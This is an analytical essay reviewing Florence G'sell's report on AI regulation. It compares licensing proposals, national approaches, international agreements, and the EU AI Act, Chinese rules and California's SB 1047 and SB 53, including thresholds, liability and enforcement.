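Some of the strongest calls for binding rules came from AI companies. In May 2023, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. Microsoft went further and proposed licences for highly capable models, for the data centres that run high-risk systems, and for AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then drew up a framework under which a company would need a licence from a new independent body. To get one, it would have to disclose information about the model, manage and test for risks, and let the body audit it.

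G'sell suspects that established firms may support licensing to keep rivals out, since they can best afford the cost. Microsoft also sells cloud computing, so rules requiring licences for data centres could strengthen its position. G'sell also notes some inconsistency, since Altman hinted within days of his Senate testimony that OpenAI might leave the EU because of the bloc's planned rules. He soon said it had no plans to leave.

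The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. Large companies did not all want the same thing. Google preferred to regulate particular uses through existing agencies, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for mandatory testing and audits. A capability threshold would also exempt most small firms, though not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, which is the rival those leaders have most reason to fear. In any case, a self-interested proposal can still be good policy. A legislator could test it by asking whether it would still improve safety if the state paid for the tests, published the criteria and had to decide by a fixed date.

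### Where countries stand

G'sell places countries on the scale less consistently. In the executive summary, she puts the United States at the laissez-faire end, China at the other, and the EU in between. In the final chapter, Britain is her clearest example of self-regulation, while the United States has moved to "encouraged self-regulation" with a growing role for federal agencies. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center kept the laissez-faire label for the United States on its web page for the second edition but used "encouraged self-regulation" in its news summary.

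Singapore is also hard to place. In the final chapter, G'sell counts its non-binding guidance as a soft form of co-regulation. But Britain had also published five non-binding principles and asked its existing regulators to apply them. In her chapter on national laws, she groups Singapore with Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that had ruled out binding AI laws for the time being.

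The scale shows that a government has choices between doing nothing and controlling everything, but it combines who writes a rule with whether anyone can enforce it. Singapore's government writes guidance that companies may ignore. Britain's Online Safety Act does nearly the reverse. It lets platforms devise their own measures, with the regulator's approval, but they face fines of up to 10% of global revenue if they break the law. The scale therefore describes a single rule better than a whole country, since Britain, which G'sell uses to illustrate self-regulation, also has a strict law that covers some AI-generated content.

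G'sell's placings also date quickly, as the six countries below show.

| Country | Placing in the July 2024 draft | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Laissez-faire, or "encouraged self-regulation" | Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025; a June 2026 order asks companies to let the government assess models before release |
| United Kingdom | Self-regulation; no AI law planned soon | A new government promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025 |
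| Japan | Moving from guidelines towards binding rules | Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, without penalties |
| South Korea | Soft approach, with an AI law under review | The AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026 |
| Canada | Comprehensive law on the way | The bill lapsed in January 2025; the government had not revived it by the end of 2025 |
| Brazil | Comprehensive law expected very soon | The Senate passed the bill in December 2024; the lower house had not voted by the end of 2025 |

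G'sell expected Brazil and Canada to legislate first, but South Korea passed a law before either of them. She was more cautious in her draft's section on Canada than in her conclusion, warning that the Canadian bill might not reach a vote before the 2025 election. South Korea's law requires companies to tell users when they are using generative AI, and to manage the risks of systems used in sensitive areas such as health care. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose any for at least the first year. Japan's law mainly promotes AI and calls for companies to cooperate with the government. South Korea and Japan now both have AI statutes, as G'sell predicted, but neither statute puts much pressure on large companies.

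The United States has changed course more than once. In 2025 it moved towards laissez-faire. Three days after revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110, Trump issued *Executive Order 14179*, which made American leadership in AI the main aim. Officials also had to look for measures taken under the old order that stood in the way of that aim, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

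In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Officials finished a voluntary testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Later that month, the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

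Formally, this is encouraged self-regulation again, with the government asking and companies agreeing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October the framework was still secret, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. If companies do not feel free to refuse, the arrangement has some of the force of a licence without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute could provide. The secrecy also makes G'sell's worry about rivals more serious, because a newcomer cannot prepare for a test whose rules only its competitors have seen.

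### The international level

AI companies operate across borders, and some of their leaders asked for international rules. In October 2023, a group including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed an expert panel, modelled on the UN's panel on climate change, to inform governments about AI. Other industry figures and researchers called for a treaty with global limits on the computing power used to train AI and a commission to check compliance. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wanted countries to accept one another's safety certificates, as they do in aviation.

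G'sell finds that governments had met only the mildest of these requests, by producing many statements of principle, most of them broad and non-binding. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, the first between governments, had 46 adherents by 2024. Of these, 41 had a national AI strategy, but a country can adopt a strategy without restraining any company. No international agreement limited training compute or model capabilities, no international body checked compliance, and a system certified as safe in one country was not guaranteed to be accepted in another.

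The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopted in May 2024, was the exception to the pattern of non-binding agreements. G'sell calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but notes that its terms are very general and leave each country wide freedom in how it deals with private companies. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 but had not taken effect by the end of 2025. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council. Signing it shows political support but does not by itself bind a country to carry it out.

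In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, both of which were still proposals when G'sell was writing. These advisory efforts can inform governments, but they cannot inspect a company or stop a release. Agreement on principles has become harder in some respects. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

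The harder gaps G'sell identified appear to remain. The EU and South Korea use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither they nor any global agreement sets a maximum. There is still no international inspectorate for AI. A network of national AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, has run joint tests that could eventually make mutual recognition possible, but no member currently has to accept another's results. The American framework may even make such cooperation harder. Conner lists as one of its open questions whether participating companies can still share their models with foreign governments.

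## Designing a binding law and enforcing it

A legislator who wants a binding law has to decide what it covers, what companies must do before releasing a product, who pays for harm and who enforces the rules. G'sell sets out these choices in a few pages of the July 2024 draft from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, then devotes well over a hundred pages to how the EU and China made them.

### General principles or graded risk

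A law can apply the same principles to every AI product, or set stricter duties for more dangerous ones. G'sell gives China as an example of the first approach and the EU as an example of the second.

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases from photographs scraped from the internet. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or grading exams, are legal, but the provider (the company that puts the product on the market under its own name) must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. At the third level, the main duty is disclosure. Providers must ensure that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine, and that the output of generative AI is marked so that software can detect it. Spam filters and most other products have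 no new duties. The levels can overlap, so a chatbot that grades exams must meet both the disclosure rule and the high-risk rules.

China has separate regulations for recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media such as deepfakes (2022) and generative AI services (2023). Providers must uphold "socialist values", stop users from generating illegal content, and label synthetic material that might confuse the public. Since September 2025, further rules have required both visible and hidden labels. China had not passed a general AI law by the end of 2025.

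Some of China's rules are very exact, although G'sell calls the Chinese approach principle-based. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks and requires providers to check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, at least 96% of which must be free of those risks. Providers also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The AI Act has no comparable figures. But the 2023 regulation does not define "socialist values", so companies may not know exactly which answers officials will object to.

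### The technology or its uses

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act regulated only uses of AI. This worked badly for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted the same duties for all such models, while France, Germany and Italy opposed any duties. They compromised on light duties for most models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", essentially the most capable.

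Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

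G'sell favours regulating the technology as well as its uses because nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model. Wang and Barocas (2025) start from the same fact in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* but argue for concentrating on uses. One model might write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, each with different dangers. A rule for the model itself can only address what these uses have in common, such as the computing power used in training, so it applies widely but does little about the dangers specific to each use.

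Wang and Barocas also warn that companies can evade rules about a particular technique. When the EU restricted crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes that may be just as risky. Wang and Barocas would regulate the technology itself only if rules on its use are impractical, the technology causes a severe and plausible danger, and the benefits outweigh the harm.

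This test is useful, and it allows more rules on models than it first appears to. A rule to stop models from helping with biological weapons could pass, because punishing the user afterwards would come too late. A rule on models to prevent biased hiring would not, because a regulator can examine the hiring tool itself.

### Checks before release

A law could let companies release models without review, require them to assess themselves, or make them wait for a licence. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on self-assessment, even for high-risk uses. The provider checks its own system, attaches the CE mark that the EU uses for product safety, and enters the system in a public database. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Self-assessment therefore shares the main weakness of self-regulation, because companies judge their own compliance.

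China's system is closer to licensing. Providers of public-facing services that can influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. In practice, companies have waited for official approval before opening chatbots to the public, as Baidu did with Ernie Bot in 2023.

Each of the four tools that Guha and colleagues studied can miss the harm it targets. A summary of training data may help a novelist find out whether a company used her books, but it does nothing for a victim of voice-cloning fraud. A register shows officials which models exist, but not how people use them. A licence granted at release may offer little protection once a user removes the model's safeguards, and auditors find only the problems they test for.

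A legislator therefore needs to identify the harm before choosing the tool. G'sell partly does this in two tables that match the risks in her survey with provisions of EU and Chinese law. But the tables show only that a relevant provision exists, and some of the matches are weak. For the nascent capabilities of advanced models, the EU table lists only the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

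### Open models and the most capable models

The AI Act excuses providers of free and open models from writing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and share the model without charge. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict users in certain ways. This probably excludes Meta's Llama models, because the largest companies need Meta's permission to use them.

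Providers lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has many users. When G'sell was writing, only the newest models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, seemed to pass the threshold. Some scholars wanted to lower the threshold to 10²⁴, while France wanted to raise it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵.

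Training compute has also become a worse guide to capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion of the model's parameters for each one. By the rule of thumb, that took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a third of the computing power set as the EU threshold. Yet R1, an open model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's leading reasoning model of the time on many tests. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a model that is better than older ones it covers. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but this helps only if officials notice them in time.

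California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

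In a related criticism, Wang and Barocas object that the bill asked developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm, although the harm depends partly on how people later adapt and use the model. Their argument is convincing for many harms, but less so for biological weapons, because a tester can learn a good deal about the risk by asking a model for dangerous instructions.

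G'sell wrote a blog post about Newsom's veto. In its news item on the report, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center quotes her as writing that "proactive guardrails should be implemented" and that bad actors should face severe consequences. But this wording comes from Newsom's veto message, so the quotation doesn't show whether she agreed with him.

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires much less of developers than the vetoed bill did. Developers must publish a report when they release a covered model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects whistleblowers, but does not require an independent audit or a way to shut the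 model down. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom's objection to judging models by size also applies to SB 53, so he probably signed it because its duties are lighter.

### Who pays for harm

When a chatbot produces something unlawful, the victim might blame the user, the company that runs the chatbot or the developer of the model. EU law shields websites that host other people's posts, but G'sell concludes that the shield doesn't cover chatbots, because they produce the content themselves. In most member states the victim still has to prove that the company was at fault, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence.

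The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier to bring. It treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and allows courts to presume a defect if a company refuses. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as physical injury, damaged property and medically recognised psychological harm. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person would often have no claim under the directive. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposed AI liability directive, which would have helped victims in cases based on fault.

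It can also be hard to decide which company is responsible. Wang and Barocas point out that courts usually hold the maker of a component liable only if the component itself is defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. This rule works only if a court can tell the component from the finished product. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, so nobody can neatly separate the original developer's work from the work of the company that fine-tuned it.

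Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This spares small firms that make minor changes, but some dangerous changes are also very cheap, as the removal of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards showed.

In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable for generating pictures of the cartoon hero Ultraman. The website argued that it had only connected users to another company's model, but the court still treated it as a provider. This approach lets victims sue the website without tracing the whole supply chain. The court awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 claimed, which is unlikely to deter a large company.

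### Who enforces the law

Legislators can create a specialist agency to enforce the law or give the job to existing agencies. The EU did both. The Commission set up an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models, while each member state chooses authorities to supervise most other AI products. In China, the Cyberspace Administration leads enforcement, and both it and other departments can order a company to suspend its service. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53.

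G'sell warned that the number of bodies involved would complicate and slow the AI Act. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Europe's standards organisations also missed the April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that explain how to meet the high-risk rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. It gave the missing standards as a main reason.

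The rules for general-purpose models stayed closer to schedule. The Act leaves many of the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, and published it on 10 July 2025, two months late but three weeks before the duties took effect. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. That chapter requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

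Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act binds them either way. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while others have to show it by different means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Act, the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply.

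### One model under three laws

Suppose a firm with an annual turnover of €2 billion trains an open model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it as a free public chatbot. That amount of computation is realistic, since Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet the EU's systemic-risk threshold? | Yes | It used five times the threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
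| Does it keep the open-source exemption? | No | The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk |
| What is the maximum fine for breaking the EU's model rules? | €60 million | The limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Does SB 53 cover it? | No | It used half the threshold of 10²⁶ operations |
| Must the firm register in China? | Yes, if it offers the chatbot to the public there | The trigger is the ability to influence public opinion |

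The firm would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It could keep the exemption if it successfully argued that its model is less dangerous than would be expected from the figure. If it had released the model before 2 August 2025, it would have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine would rise to 7% of turnover, or €140 million, if the chatbot broke one of the Act's bans, for example by exploiting vulnerable people in a way that caused them significant harm.

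In California, the firm easily passes the revenue test, but that matters only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. SB 53 counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, so the firm could cross the threshold if its fine-tuning more than doubled the total compute. Even then, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation.

In China, the firm would not have to register the model just for publishing its weights or using it only internally. But a much smaller model would have to be registered if it ran a popular public chatbot.

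The laws differ in scope because each government is worried about different dangers. California's law focuses on catastrophes that the very largest models might cause. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it makes sense that its computing-power threshold is lower. China is mainly concerned with what the public reads and sees, which depends little on how much computing power went into the model.

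### The five closing observations

G'sell draws five observations from her survey. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center repeats all five, in shorter form, on its page for the second edition.

G'sell's first recommendation is that governments should regulate the technology as well as its uses. This makes sense because general-purpose models are unpredictable, and both the EU and California now have duties for models. G'sell also points to the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up, but these are weaker support because most of them can test models but can't bind companies. She doesn't say which duties should apply to models or where a threshold should be. A threshold based on compute alone would be risky after DeepSeek's R1.

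The second observation, the most specific of the five, is that governments should require transparency and outside testing. G'sell wants both developers and outsiders to test models rigorously before release for performance, bias, alignment and potential for significant harm. She doesn't say who should choose or pay the testers, or whether a bad result should stop the release. Legislators have found it easier to require disclosure than testing. SB 53 requires large developers to say how much outsiders were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to involve any. The EU's code goes further, but the AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, gives independent researchers no right to company data. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much outsiders can find out, but it took place after the damage was done.

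Events have most supported G'sell's third observation, that enforcement matters at least as much as legislation. She recommends hiring AI experts, who are scarce and expensive, and working with companies and civil society to explain how the rules apply to new cases. She doesn't estimate how many staff a regulator needs or what they would cost. The problems with the AI Act's high-risk rules also show that enforcement is hard to separate from drafting. Legislators had set a date for duties that depended on unfinished standards, and more inspectors would not have solved that.

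G'sell's fourth observation is that people outside a few large companies might need public investment to build leading models. The high cost of training supports this, but she only calls the investment "massive" and doesn't say who should receive it. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the compute used for the hypothetical model. Public bodies can evidently build a useful model, but competing with the leading companies would cost far more. SB 53 also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but building it depends on separate funding. Public money could reduce the power of the largest companies, but a public model would still need safety testing.

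The last observation, that governments should weigh the benefits and risks of open models, is the least specific, and almost anyone in the debate could accept it. The EU is more definite and relaxes some duties for open models unless they pose systemic risk. But it presumes systemic risk from training compute, so R1 could qualify for the exemption while older, less capable models do not. It would be better to base the decision on tests of what a model can do, completed before the developer publishes the weights.
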